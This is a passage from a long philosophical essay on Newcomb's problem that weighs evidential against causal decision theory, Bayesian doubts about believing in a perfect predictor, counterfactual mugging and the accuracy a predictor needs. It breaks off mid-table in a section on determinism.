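A follower of EDT who took these records as her guide would take both boxes when facing the predictor on the left and one box when facing the predictor on the right. The figure of 99% is the same for both, so it can't tell her what to do. If R₁ is the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and R₂ its accuracy about two-boxers, one-boxing is worth R₁ × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − R₂ × $1,000,000. EDT therefore favours one box when

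R₁ + R₂ > 1.001.

A predictor that always says "two" has R₁ = 0 and R₂ = 1, so it falls just short.

Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal replies that one should fix the accuracy for each act separately, because that measures the predictor's skill and does not change with the mix of people who take part. Nozick had already partly done this when he supposed, in a passage that Craig summarises, that everyone who took one box had found the million and that all the "shrewdies" who took both had left with $1,000.

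A perfect predictor also removes most of the gap, because it is never wrong about anyone, including one-boxers. But a flawless record is not enough if it contains no one-boxers. If all 10,000 people had taken both boxes, someone who always predicted two-boxing would have been right every time, but the record would have given no evidence about what happens to people who take one.

### Two games in one story

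Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, hold that the story leaves out something larger, namely which game the chooser is playing. (Benford knew Newcomb, who said that he would just take the one box, since there was no sense in fighting a God-like being.) Let y be the chooser's act and g the predictor's guess. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting up the probability of any combination of them:

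P(y and g) = P(g given y) × P(y)

P(y and g) = P(y given g) × P(g)

Wolpert and Benford illustrate each with a character. Fearful thinks the predictor controls P(g given y), which is its accuracy, and the chooser controls only P(y). If the accuracy is high, she does best by making sure she takes one box. Realist thinks the predictor controls only P(g), because it moves before she does, and the chooser controls P(y given g). Since she can't see the guess, she has to set P(y given g) to the same value whatever g is. She does best by making sure she takes both boxes.

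Both characters reason correctly about their own game, but nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate about each act, and the chooser tries to use the freedom Realist says she has by tossing a coin unconnected with the guess. If her act is independent of the guess, the probability that the predictor guessed "one" is the same whether she takes one box or two. But 90% accuracy requires this probability to be 0.9 if she takes one and 0.1 if she takes two. So either the coin is connected with the guess, or the predictor is less than 90% accurate about at least one of the acts.

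The same conflict arises at an accuracy of 60%, which is why Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a "red herring". In a revised version of the paper, they call games like this "over-played", meaning that the players have moves available that no single set of probabilities can satisfy together. The analysis is also the same if the machine makes its "prediction" after the choice.

The mathematics is right, but Neal points out that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, the problem's defining feature. Two-boxers do not need that game, because a follower of CDT can accept everything Fearful believes about the statistics, including that people who take both boxes usually leave with $1,000. She leaves P(g given y) out of her calculation, and Lewis, whom Neal quotes, thought this omission essential to CDT. Once the story fixes the predictor's accuracy for each act, one-boxers and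 two-boxers can therefore agree about every probability in it and still disagree about what to do.

### Knowing one's own reasons

Many everyday choices look like Newcomb's problem. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, Gallow gives the example of Calvinists, who believe God settled long ago who will go to heaven. A Calvinist who resists temptation gains evidence that she is among the saved, though she cannot affect whether she is. Bermúdez, a contributor to the collection, accepts that people face such choices. But he counts a choice as a Newcomb problem only if following EDT would lead to a different choice than following CDT, and he argues that in realistic cases both lead to the same one.

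His argument develops an older one known as the tickle defence, which concerns a case where smoking is harmless but a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. Smokers would then get cancer more often than other people, and a follower of EDT might give up smoking because it is evidence of having the gene. But the gene makes people smoke only by making them want to. Someone who notices the craving, the "tickle", already has that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it.

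The same can happen with the boxes. Suppose that half of all players lean towards one box when Omega examines them and half lean towards two. Omega detects each player's leaning without error and predicts that she will follow it, and nine players in ten do. Omega is then right 90% of the time about each act. A player who has no idea how she was leaning learns something about the money from her own choice, so EDT tells her to take one box. But suppose she remembers that she was leaning towards one. Then she knows that the million is there, and

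P(full given that she takes one) = P(full given that she takes both) = 1.

She expects $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from two. If she remembers leaning towards two, she knows that the opaque box is empty, and taking both is again better by $1,000. EDT now recommends taking both boxes in either case, as CDT does.

Ahmed, following Lewis, doubts that people know their own minds this well, because unconscious beliefs and desires can move people just as conscious ones do. Bermúdez replies that the argument needs only a little self-knowledge, and that nobody faces Newcomb's problem without it. To see that the two rules conflict, the chooser must know what probability and value she gives each outcome, and that she maximises expected value.

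Ellery Eells based the argument on this kind of self-knowledge in the 1980s. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells assumed any common cause of a rational person's act and the prediction must work through her beliefs and desires. If she knows these, knowledge Eells called a "metatickle", her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

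Huttegger finds it unclear which beliefs and desires Eells had in mind, because the chooser's can change as she deliberates. If she becomes more confident that she will take one box, she should also become more confident that it is full. That can change the expected values of her options, which can change what she expects to do. Richard Jeffrey said that the beliefs and desires that count are the ones she ends up with. But Brian Skyrms showed that, even on Eells and Jeffrey's assumptions, deliberation as they conceive it does not robustly make EDT and CDT agree. Huttegger describes other models of deliberation in which the two agree in more cases. On his account, they conflict only when the chooser expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

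A further difficulty is that the argument takes away much of what made the predictor interesting. Let T be everything the chooser knows about her own state of mind, and suppose, as Bermúdez needs, that given T her act provides no further evidence about the prediction. Let a be the probability, given T, that she takes one box, and s the probability, given T, that Omega predicted one. The probability that Omega is right about her is then

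a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s).

If she is evenly undecided, a is 0.5 and the sum is 0.5 whatever s is, so she must think that Omega is no more likely than a coin toss to be right about her. If Omega is perfect, the sum must be 1, which happens only when a and s are both 1 or both 0. She would then have to be certain, from self-knowledge, of what she was going to do while she was still making up her mind.

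Neal's definition of the problem excludes this outcome. He requires that nothing the chooser knows, including how her deliberation is going, should alter her confidence that the prediction matches whichever act she chooses. Bermúdez therefore has to argue that no self-aware person could reasonably meet this requirement. His argument raises the question of where such confidence could come from, which Neal tries to answer with scenarios that need no new technology. But it does not show that the description of the problem contradicts itself.

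### Is there anything left to choose?

The last complaint applies most strongly to a perfect predictor. Don Locke, whom Craig quotes, argued that once an infallible predictor has made its prediction, the chooser cannot choose differently, just as the predictor cannot go back and predict differently. Bar-Hillel and Margalit held that the chooser's free choice is an illusion, but that the chooser must act as if it were real.

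Writers on internet forums revived this view in 2025 and 2026. One of them imagines a chooser who must submit a computer program to pick the boxes for her. A programmer reads the code and fills the boxes accordingly. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that she should submit a program that takes one box, and it makes no sense to ask what the program ought to do once it is running. The writer argues that if Omega is perfect, a person is in the program's position once Omega scans her brain. She made her real decision when she last thought about such problems before the scan, and she has only been carrying it out since. Another writer claims that a person is not free in an act if someone can predict it better than chance, however hard she tries to prevent this.

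Some philosophers keep free choice but place the decision earlier. Neal reports Wolfgang Spohn's view that reflecting on the boxes only reveals a decision that was already latent in the chooser. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, compare decisions to golf swings, which take time and must be coherent from start to finish, and conclude that the standard argument for two boxes is mistaken. Burgess divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gathered its information. He argues that people should commit to one box in the first stage, but that anyone who reaches the second should take both. He compares this with the toxin puzzle, in which someone can win a fortune by intending to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not he then drinks it. That person has a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

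Neal replies to Spohn and to Viger and his colleagues that people plainly can reconsider a view they already hold and change it. The forum writer could respond that a perfect Omega foresaw the reconsidering too. But if an act isn't a decision once earlier events have fixed it, then nobody in a deterministic world has ever decided anything, because the state of the universe before they were born had already fixed all their acts. That would rule out the earlier decision, to which the writer wanted to move the problem, as well as the later one. The comparison with a program also overlooks that what a person does after the scan still depends on how she reasons. In the forum discussions, one reader compared this to a calculator, which still has to do the addition to get 71 + 12, even though everyone can foresee that it will show 83.

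The claim about beating chance fails for a different reason. Its author accepts that correctly predicting that a friend will get out of bed tomorrow does not show that the friend was unfree, because the friend wasn't trying to prove the prediction wrong. A one-boxer isn't trying to do that either, since she gets the million she wants only if Omega has predicted her choice correctly.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, answers a similar worry from Jeffrey, who concluded late in life that they are not. Jeffrey thought that people in these problems have too much evidence about how their acts are correlated with the state of the world, and he compared the problems to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs back to its own foot. Joyce replies that deliberators are free to believe what they want about their own acts. When Alice decides to take one box, her decision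 makes her confident that she will, whatever the statistics about people like her had suggested. Evidence about her brain does not have to determine what she believes she will do before she decides.

This is a compatibilist answer, meaning it allows a choice to be free even if earlier events determined it. Joyce later built it into a definition of the problem, as Gallow reports. In this definition, the chooser is certain that she will take one box if and only if her brain was in the corresponding state when the predictor examined it. But she does not know which state it was in, and she finds out by deciding.

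Philosophers disagree about whether people can assign probabilities to their own acts while they still regard those acts as open to them. According to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Levi and Spohn hold that they cannot, and Joyce and Hájek hold that they can. The answer matters more to EDT than to CDT. Reuben Stern argues that if the chooser can act in a way that the predictor could not foresee, EDT, like CDT, will tell her to take both boxes. Gallow points out that followers of CDT take both boxes whether or not anyone can foresee it. Showing that people do or don't have free choices would therefore not settle which rule is right.

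Terence Horgan argued that a person who does have a choice can know that her act will match a perfect predictor's prediction without relying on any evidence about which act she will choose. She can then set aside the two outcomes in which the prediction is wrong and compare a million dollars with a thousand. He had earlier made a similar argument about "would" statements. As Craig describes it, Horgan held that when Alice asks what would happen if she took both boxes, she should keep Omega's accuracy fixed and let the past differ, so that Omega would have predicted that she would take both. Lewis kept the past fixed instead, so that a one-boxer who had taken both boxes would have had $1,000 more.

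A critic objects that nobody could have the knowledge Horgan describes, because knowing that an act will match a prediction requires knowing both. But people often know that two things will match without knowing either one. Someone who has tested a thermometer knows that tomorrow's reading will match tomorrow's temperature. The critic adds that whatever links the prediction to the act must either bypass the chooser's deliberation, in which case she has no choice, or leave her choice open, in which case she can't be sure of the match. A predictor that works out how she will deliberate does neither, because it predicts her act correctly by getting her reasons right.

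Horgan came to believe that his own argument and the two-boxers' argument from dominance each rest on a principle that is part of what it means to be rational, and that the two principles contradict each other in Newcomb's problem. He called this a "deep antinomy of practical reason" and did not think he had refuted the two-boxers' argument.

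## The Bayesian view that no one should believe they have met Omega

Bermúdez asked how a rational person could come to believe what the chooser in Newcomb's problem has to believe. This challenge does not depend on Omega being physically or logically impossible. Because people who say they can foresee a stranger's choice are usually guessing or cheating, some critics conclude that a sensible person should give Omega no credence, or so little that no demonstration could persuade them.

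### Priors of zero

Bayesians revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, which follows from the ratio formula. For a hypothesis H and evidence E with a probability above zero,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

If the prior P(H) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever E is. *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (Cook 2008) compares a musician who identifies composers correctly ten times out of ten with a drunk who predicts ten coin tosses out of ten. Most people would trust the musician more at first, and the ten successes should make them more confident in both. But someone who began by thinking it impossible for drunks to predict coin tosses will be just as sure of that even after ten million successes.

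Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, called this "unreasonably rigid". He proposed that when a quantity has finitely many possible values, nobody should give any of them probability zero. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

Lindley describes someone who is certain that a string of zeros and ones comes from a fair coin. After seeing 100 zeros in a row, she still thinks the next digit is as likely to be a one as a zero, because she has ruled out every other explanation. In the same way, a person who is certain that Omega only guesses could watch it get 100 choices right and still give it an even chance on the next. Lindley also pointed out that if one scientist rules out what another thinks possible, no experiment can settle their disagreement.

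A critic who stops assigning Omega a probability of zero still has to say what the probability is. *Is Omega Impossible?*, a LessWrong post, includes a story about the physicist Richard Feynman, retold from memory. A NASA engineer told Feynman that a rocket motor had zero probability of exploding on take-off. When Feynman objected, the engineer changed his answer to "epsilon", a very small number, and Feynman asked him what epsilon was and how he had arrived at it.

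Lindley made an exception for logic. On his view, someone who has established the millionth digit of pi by a long and accurate calculation may give the other nine digits probability zero. Crocker, in *For Bayes*, thinks Lindley was wrong about this, because beings who are not omniscient are never certain enough, even of simple mathematics, to justify a probability of 1.

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky would drop 0 and 1 as probabilities. He measures belief in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels, and evidence that is 100 times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false adds 20. Zero lies at minus infinity on this scale, so no finite amount of evidence could justify moving to it or away from it. He also doubted that people can be 99.99% confident of claims like "53 is a prime number". In *Infinite Certainty*,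 de Blanc (2008) quotes his argument that anyone who tried to make 10,000 independent statements of that sort would get more than one wrong.

In ordinary probability theory, the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, and "this toss lands both heads and tails" has probability zero. Yudkowsky accepts that, under his proposal, mathematicians would have to derive some theorems again without these facts. He could get most of what he wants with less change by leaving contradictions at probability zero and admitting that people are often unsure whether something is a contradiction.

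This matters for Omega because the two reasons for doubting it justify different probabilities. There cannot be an Omega that is certain to be right and must show its prediction to somebody who will do the opposite. The proof is two lines long, and anyone who has checked it can reasonably give such an Omega a probability of zero. The argument that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem is long and disputed, so someone who is 99% confident in it should still leave a 1% chance that the problem makes sense, and some part of that for Omega. *Is Omega Impossible?* does not separate the two kinds of doubt. It suggests that assuming Omega might be like assuming that 2 + 2 = 5, which would justify a prior of zero if the comparison were sound. It then suggests that nobody should believe in Omega because stage magicians perform similar feats, but that justifies only a low prior.

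### What a perfect record can show

Suppose that Alice has no idea how accurate Omega is. She spreads her belief evenly over every accuracy, R, from 0 to 1, and assumes that R is the same for both acts. She then watches Omega get 100 predictions right out of 100. A predictor with accuracy R does this with probability R¹⁰⁰, so by Bayes' theorem her new probability density is proportional to R¹⁰⁰. For the total to be 1, the density must be 101 × R¹⁰⁰. Her expected accuracy is then

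integral from 0 to 1 of R × 101R¹⁰⁰ = 101/102, or about 0.990.

By the EDT calculation, one box is now worth about $990,200 to her and both boxes about $10,800. Yet she still gives probability zero to the claim that Omega is perfect, as she did before the 100 successes and would after a billion. Under a smooth density, the probability that R lies in some range is the area under the curve over that range, and the area over the single point R = 1 is zero.

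Alice has followed Cromwell's rule. For continuous quantities, Lindley required only that the density be nowhere zero, and hers began at 1 everywhere. But she has broken a stricter principle, regularity, which forbids giving probability zero to anything logically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses a similar case against that principle. Someone who spreads her belief evenly over the possible biases of a coin gives probability zero to "the coin is exactly fair", yet her beliefs seem coherent.

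Defenders of regularity reply that her probability should be infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Others give up regularity but hold that she can think a given infinite sequence of fair coin tosses more probable than a contradiction, even though she assigns both probability zero. Hájek attacks regularity more directly in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, arguing that it conflicts with the Bayesians' own theory of rational action.

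Giving "Omega is perfect" probability zero would cause trouble if Alice ever had to condition on it, because the standard rules for updating are "hamstrung", as Earman puts it in *Believing the Unbelievable*, when an event of probability zero occurs. But Pruss (2021), in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, observes that this is no reason to avoid zeros for things one will never condition on. Alice never has to condition on Omega's perfection, because she only ever observes a finite record, and no finite record amounts to perfection.

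She could also start by giving a positive probability to exactly R = 1. This would make sense if she thought that Omega might run an exact copy of a deterministic program, which would be right every time. Suppose she gives R = 1 a probability of one in a million and spreads the rest evenly from 0 to 1. A perfect predictor is certain to get 100 out of 100. If R comes from the even spread, the probability of 100 successes is the integral of R¹⁰⁰, which is 1/101. The record therefore multiplies the odds on perfection by 101, from about one in a million to about one in 9,900. After n successes the multiplier is n + 1, so she would need nearly a million in a row before she thought perfection as likely as not. A single mistake would permanently reduce the probability of perfection to zero.

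This makes little difference to her decision. EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, and her estimate passed that threshold early in the record. Evidence can hardly produce the belief that the limit case requires, but a follower of EDT only needs to believe that the accuracy is above the threshold, and people can form that belief by counting correct predictions.

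### The conjuring trick

So far Alice has assumed that Omega plays fair, but *Is Omega Impossible?* calls a record of 100 correct predictions out of 100 "PATHETIC evidence" that Omega isn't a con man. Magicians make a signed card appear inside a sealed envelope by sliding it through a slit, and a box that looks sealed could have a slit too.

To put numbers on the complaint, suppose Alice's prior that Omega genuinely predicts is one in a billion, and her prior that it uses some trick that would always look successful is one in ten thousand. She is almost certain that Omega just guesses, with an even chance of being right each time.

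| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of 100 successes in 100 | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega guesses | about 0.9999 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | about 8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Conjuring trick | 0.0001 | 1 | about 0.99999 |
| Genuine prediction | 0.000000001 | 1 | about 0.00001 |

The record rules out guessing and makes genuine prediction 10,000 times more probable than before. But a trick is still 100,000 times more probable than genuine prediction, just as it was at the start. Another million successes would not change that ratio, because both hypotheses imply success every time.

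The physicist E. T. Jaynes made this argument about extrasensory perception in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. He had not been present at the telepathy experiments he discussed and could vouch only that a real publication had reported them. He gave telepathy a prior above zero, but he thought many other explanations of the data more plausible, and the experiments had ruled none of them out. If deception starts out more probable than telepathy, more astonishing results should make a reader more confident that deception produced them.

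Earlier defenders of ESP research had objected to this sort of reasoning. Price had used modern science as a reason to suspect ESP experimenters of fraud, and Meehl and Scriven's *Compatibility of Science and ESP* compared him to a man who might have called Michelson and Morley liars because their measurements of light didn't fit the physics of the day. Diaconis (1978), a statistician reviewing the ESP experiments, likewise noted that scientists had once refused to believe in meteorites. These examples are a good reason not to set the prior for a surprising claim too low, but they don't justify ignoring the possibility of fraud or make a long run of successes any better at ruling it out.

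Better controls can make Omega's success stronger evidence of genuine prediction. Diaconis wrote that flaws in such experiments are hard to spot in published records and are often found by skilled observers who were in the room, and he suggested that magicians and psychologists regularly serve as observers. Suppose Alice supplies her own locked box and thinks a trick would have only a one in ten chance of working despite this precaution. If Omega succeeds again, the odds in favour of a trick fall from 100,000:1 to 10,000:1. If Omega succeeded under five precautions of this strength, genuine prediction would be as likely as a trick, and after ten the odds would be 100,000:1 in its favour. Each precaution has to catch tricks that the others would miss. Using the same locked box ten times would not be enough, since a trick that opens it once can probably open it again.

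So someone could come to believe in Omega, but not from the evidence usually given in Newcomb's problem. Until Alice believes in Omega, what she should do depends on how she thinks the trick works.

| How the trick works | Better act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Omega fills or empties the box after the choice | One box | The choice causes the million to be there |
| Omega asks people beforehand what they will do, and believes them | Both boxes, after promising to take one | What she does later cannot change her answer |
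| Omega relies on what she has published about the problem | Both boxes | She already knows what she wrote |
| The earlier players were accomplices | Both boxes | Their results are no evidence about her box |

*Is Omega Impossible?* assumes a trick of the first kind and favors taking one box. A reader of the post imagined an Omega that just asks people what they will choose, which would do better than chance because some people are honest. EDT and CDT agree in each row because Alice's act either causes the contents of the box or provides no evidence about them.

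She does not have to know which trick it is. Let q be her probability that Omega adjusts the box after she chooses. In that case one-boxing gains her $999,000. If the contents are already fixed and her choice gives no evidence about them, it loses her $1,000. One-boxing is better on average when

q × $999,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000,

which means when q is above one in a thousand. Anyone who strongly suspects a conjuring trick will probably give a hidden flap more than that. A follower of CDT, who would take both boxes from a genuine Omega, should therefore take one from an Omega she thinks is a fraud.

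That is sound advice for a person facing a showman with two boxes, but it does not answer Newcomb's question, because Nozick stipulated that nobody touches the boxes after the prediction. A reader of the post replied that the problem also stipulates that the chooser is certain of Omega's honesty. Whether someone may reject these stipulations is a separate question from whether evidence could ever be enough to meet them.

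### What the predictor knows that the chooser does not

A Bayesian could set aside perfection and ask only how much better informed Omega is than the chooser. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a theorem about this. He splits Alice, the chooser, into two systems, Emma, who has the beliefs, and Dan, who makes the decision. Emma gives probability p to Dan's taking one box, with p strictly between 0 and 1, because conditioning on an act she had ruled out would be meaningless.

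Emma believes that Omega is a Bayesian who shares her prior and has all her data and perhaps more. Omega works out its own probability, w, that Dan will take one box. It then tosses a biased coin to fill the opaque box with probability w, the rule Aaronson proposed for people who randomise. Emma doesn't know w, but she should expect it to equal her own probability, p, on average. If she expected it to be higher, she ought to raise p at once, since she regards Omega as a better-informed version of herself. How far w might lie from p matters, so let σ² be the variance of w, its average squared distance from p.

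For any given w, Dan takes one box with probability w and the box is full with probability w. These are independent once w is fixed, so both happen with probability w². The average of w² is p² + σ². Dividing by p gives the first line below, and a similar calculation gives the second:

P(full given one box) = p + σ²/p

P(full given both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p).

The difference between them is σ²/(p(1 − p)). Taking one box gives up a certain $1,000 for this increase in the chance of a million, so Emma prefers it if and only if

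σ²/(p(1 − p)) ≥ $1,000/$1,000,000 = 0.001.

If Omega has only the data Emma has, w is certain to equal p, so the variance is zero and she prefers both boxes however large the prize. If Omega knows exactly what Dan will do, w is always 0 or 1, so the left-hand side reaches its maximum of 1 and she prefers one box. Omega needs to know only slightly more than Emma for her to prefer one box. Suppose p is 0.5 and Emma thinks Omega's estimate is equally likely to be 0.516 or 0.484. The variance is 0.000256, the left-hand side is 0.001024, and one-boxing is already better by $24.

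Hoang concludes that the right choice depends on Emma's prior about the predictor's extra data. He also proves that more data never lowers the variance, so the better informed she thinks Omega is, the stronger her case for one-boxing. This quantifies the dispute between Ahmed and Bermúdez over self-knowledge. If Bermúdez is right about reflective choosers, σ² is in effect zero. But on Hoang's figures, one-boxing is the better choice even if a chooser falls only slightly short of full self-knowledge.

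Hoang compares acts by expected value conditional on each act, as EDT does, so his theorem gives a follower of CDT no reason to change her mind. The theorem also assumes that Omega and Emma share a prior. Hoang conjectures, but has not proved, that if their priors differed, one-boxing would still be better when Omega is sufficiently well informed, as long as Emma gave Omega's actual prior some positive probability. Cases where each has data the other lacks are even harder to analyse.

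In a second theorem of Hoang's, there are n boxes, and Omega puts the prize in the first one that Emma thinks Dan has at most a 1/n chance of choosing. Omega does this without predicting what Dan will do. If Emma is certain that Omega knows her data and her prior, she can work out where the prize is. But with ten boxes, she must still think Dan is at least 90% likely to choose a different one, because otherwise the prize would not be there. No decision rule can guarantee that Emma will choose what she judges to be best against an Omega who can exploit her uncertainty about herself.

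### Omega's opposite

In Newcomb's problem, Alice can consider the evidence about the Omega in front of her and ignore beings she has not met. This is harder in counterfactual mugging. Before the coin toss, a policy of paying $100 on tails is worth $4,950, but only if Omega is going to turn up. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined another trustworthy being, No-mega, who asks for nothing, predicts whether someone would have paid Omega, and gives $10,000 to those who would have refused.

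Let a be the prior probability that Omega will come and play its game, and b the prior probability that No-mega will come. A policy of paying is worth a × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth b × $10,000. Paying is better if

a/b > 10,000/4,950, or about 2.02.

Alice should be willing to pay if her prior for No-mega is less than about half her prior for Omega, however small both are. If Omega's prior is one in a trillion and No-mega's is one in four trillion, she should be willing to pay, even though she will almost certainly never meet either. Another commenter asked what someone should resolve to do before opening a magic box that releases No-mega with a stated probability and Omega otherwise. By the same arithmetic, that person should resolve to pay if No-mega's probability is below about 33%.

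Human fraud adds another term. Suppose c is the prior probability that an impostor will tell Omega's story convincingly and pocket the $100. Ignoring No-mega, paying is then better than refusing only if c is less than 49.5 times a. At the odds Alice gave a conjuring trick, 100,000 to 1, she should refuse. Suspicion of a trick was a reason to one-box in Newcomb's problem because one possible trick pays one-boxers a million dollars, but the obvious trick here pays nothing.

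Several readers thought that No-mega stops mattering once Omega appears, because Omega's probability is then close to 1 and No-mega's is still tiny. This is true for someone who updates on what she sees. But Omega also tells her that the coin landed tails, and if she updates on that too, she has no reason to pay. To justify paying while ignoring No-mega, she would have to update on Omega's appearance but not on the result of the coin toss.

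*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post by the LessWrong user MBlume, asks which information an agent should use to decide whether to pay Omega. An urn holds a red or a blue marble. If the marble is red, Omega gives 1,000 units of value to anyone it predicts would have paid if it were blue. If it is blue, Omega asks for 1,000 units. Alice has studied the urn for years, and her probability of red has gone up and down. When it is 0.6, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 200 units, and when it is 0.4, the expected value is −200. One reader answered that she should use her current probability. But by the time Omega asks her to pay, it has told her that the marble is blue, so her probability of red is zero.

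UDT gives a more exact answer, in which Alice's policy can still depend on what she has observed. She would have learned the same things in her years of study whether Omega then came to pay her or to ask her for payment, so her decision can depend on what she learned. If it made red more likely than blue, she pays. Her decision cannot depend on Omega's announcement that the marble is blue, because Omega announces this only when she loses.

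The same reasoning applies to No-mega. Suppose Alice has read reliable reports of a thousand Omegas and not one No-mega. She would have read them whichever being later came to her door, so they count in favour of paying. But Omega's own arrival doesn't count, because No-mega acts in a world where Omega has not arrived, and rewards or ignores her according to what she would do if it had. An updateless agent facing Omega must therefore still give No-mega the weight it had before Omega arrived. One participant in the discussion concluded that Omega would have to prove to Alice that her prior had favoured it all along, and called this "a very tall order".

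Newcomb's problem has a similar difficulty. Someone could invent a No-mega that gives a million dollars to people who would take both boxes if they met Omega. A follower of EDT who is looking at Omega's boxes can ignore No-mega. A follower of UDT can ignore it only if they assign Omega a higher prior probability than No-mega, by a factor of at least 1.001 if Omega is perfect.

One commenter argued by symmetry that the effects of all such beings cancel, because for every being that rewards people who would pay Omega, there is an equally probable one that rewards people who would not. Omega would have no such counterpart, because the counterpart would have to lie about being Omega, and Omega is honest in the story. Other readers objected that if honesty can make one being more probable than its counterpart, the two need not be equally probable in general. The commenter admitted having no proof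 that a small imbalance among these very improbable beings would not dominate the sum.

Nesov's own defence was that the problem as he set it excludes No-megas. If so, b is zero and paying is the better policy. But according to one reader, Nesov conceded that he did not know what he would do if he met Omega in real life, because nobody knows whether Omegas outnumber No-megas.

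## The view that a fallible predictor is enough, and could be built

EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. Proofs that nobody could be infallible therefore leave most of the problem unaffected. Doubts about whether anyone could believe in Omega also seem weaker if the predictor is a research team with questionnaires and a large budget. Neal argues that such a team could predict well enough with present-day methods.

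### How accurate is accurate enough?

Suppose Omega is right with probability R whichever act the chooser takes. EDT values one box at R × $1,000,000. It values both boxes at $1,000 plus (1 − R) × $1,000,000, because the million is there only if Omega was wrong. One box is better when

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000.

Collecting the terms in R gives R × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, so R must be above 0.5005.

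| Accuracy (R) | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in every row, so the two theories conflict in every row below the second. The threshold is so low because the big prize is a thousand times the small one. If it were only ten times as large, R would have to exceed 0.55.

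Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6, and he thought it "crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct". Neal disagrees and thinks many people would take one box even at 0.6. Later writers have used predictors that are less than almost certain to be correct. Gallow, Frank Arntzenius and Ahmed all use one that is right 90% of the time. Ahmed and Huw Price use 95%, but their argument that one-boxers get a better average return works just as well at 51%, where one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000.

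Nozick's remark is a guess about psychology, and if it is right, it is evidence against EDT as an explanation of why people one-box. By EDT's calculation, somebody who takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is 0.99 but both when it is 0.6 gives up an expected $199,000 in the second case, so she must be choosing for some other reason. Neal gives a better reason for wanting high accuracy, which is that it makes the figure easier to apply to oneself. If Omega is right about 90% of people, a chooser may suspect that she is in the other 10%, but this is much harder to believe if Omega is right about 99.99%.

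### Does certainty make a difference?

Arif Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) that it is irrational to treat a perfect predictor as a different matter from one that is right 99% of the time. He attributes this common view to a well-documented cognitive illusion. He calls a predictor infallible if it is certain to be in fact correct, even if it could have been wrong.

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described the most familiar illusion about certainty. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Yet the two pairs differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. No way of valuing the prizes makes both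 preferences maximise expected value. People seem to give the step from 99% to 100% more weight than a step from 10% to 11%.

In Newcomb's problem, expected value gives no such weight to the final step to perfect accuracy. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds $20,000 to the advantage of taking one box under EDT, whether from 60% to 61% or from 99% to 100%, and adds nothing under CDT. A person who takes both boxes at 99% and one box at 100% therefore follows neither rule.

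A mixed case brings out what is wrong with her position. Suppose she would take one box from an infallible Omega, on the grounds that a million is better than a thousand. Now let Omega be infallible on some days and toss a coin on the others, without telling her which kind of day it is. If a fraction x of the days are infallible, Omega's overall accuracy is x + (1 − x)/2. On an infallible day, by her own reasoning, one-boxing gains her $999,000, and on a coin-tossing day it costs her $1,000. She should one-box if

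x × $999,000 > (1 − x) × $1,000,

which means when x is above 0.001. Omega's accuracy is then above 0.5005, the same threshold as before. So if she weighs the two kinds of day by their probabilities, she cannot reserve one-boxing for the perfect predictor, at least where the errors come from coin tosses. A consistent two-boxer avoids the argument by taking both boxes on infallible days too.

She might answer that with an infallible Omega, taking both boxes and finding the million is impossible, not just certain not to happen, so it should not count at all. Ahmed's definition doesn't make it impossible, since a predictor can be certain to be right even though it could err. She needs Horgan's reading of "would" statements, which lets the past vary with the act. Two-boxers usually follow Lewis and hold the past fixed. On their reading, one of the sentences "If I were to one-box, Omega would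 have predicted it" and "If I were to two-box, Omega would have predicted it" has to be false, even if Omega always predicts correctly. *Two-boxing is irrational* calls this dubious as a claim about English, because speakers often let the past vary when they use such sentences. Two-boxers can concede this fair point about English and reply that their reading is the one that matters for choice.

### When the past is the predictor

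Determinism gives a better reason for treating some predictors as special. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes Suzie, who believes that earlier events have already caused whichever choice she is about to make, but that she is still free to make it. She must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the world yesterday was in a state that would cause her to take Bet 2 now.

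| | P is true | P is false |
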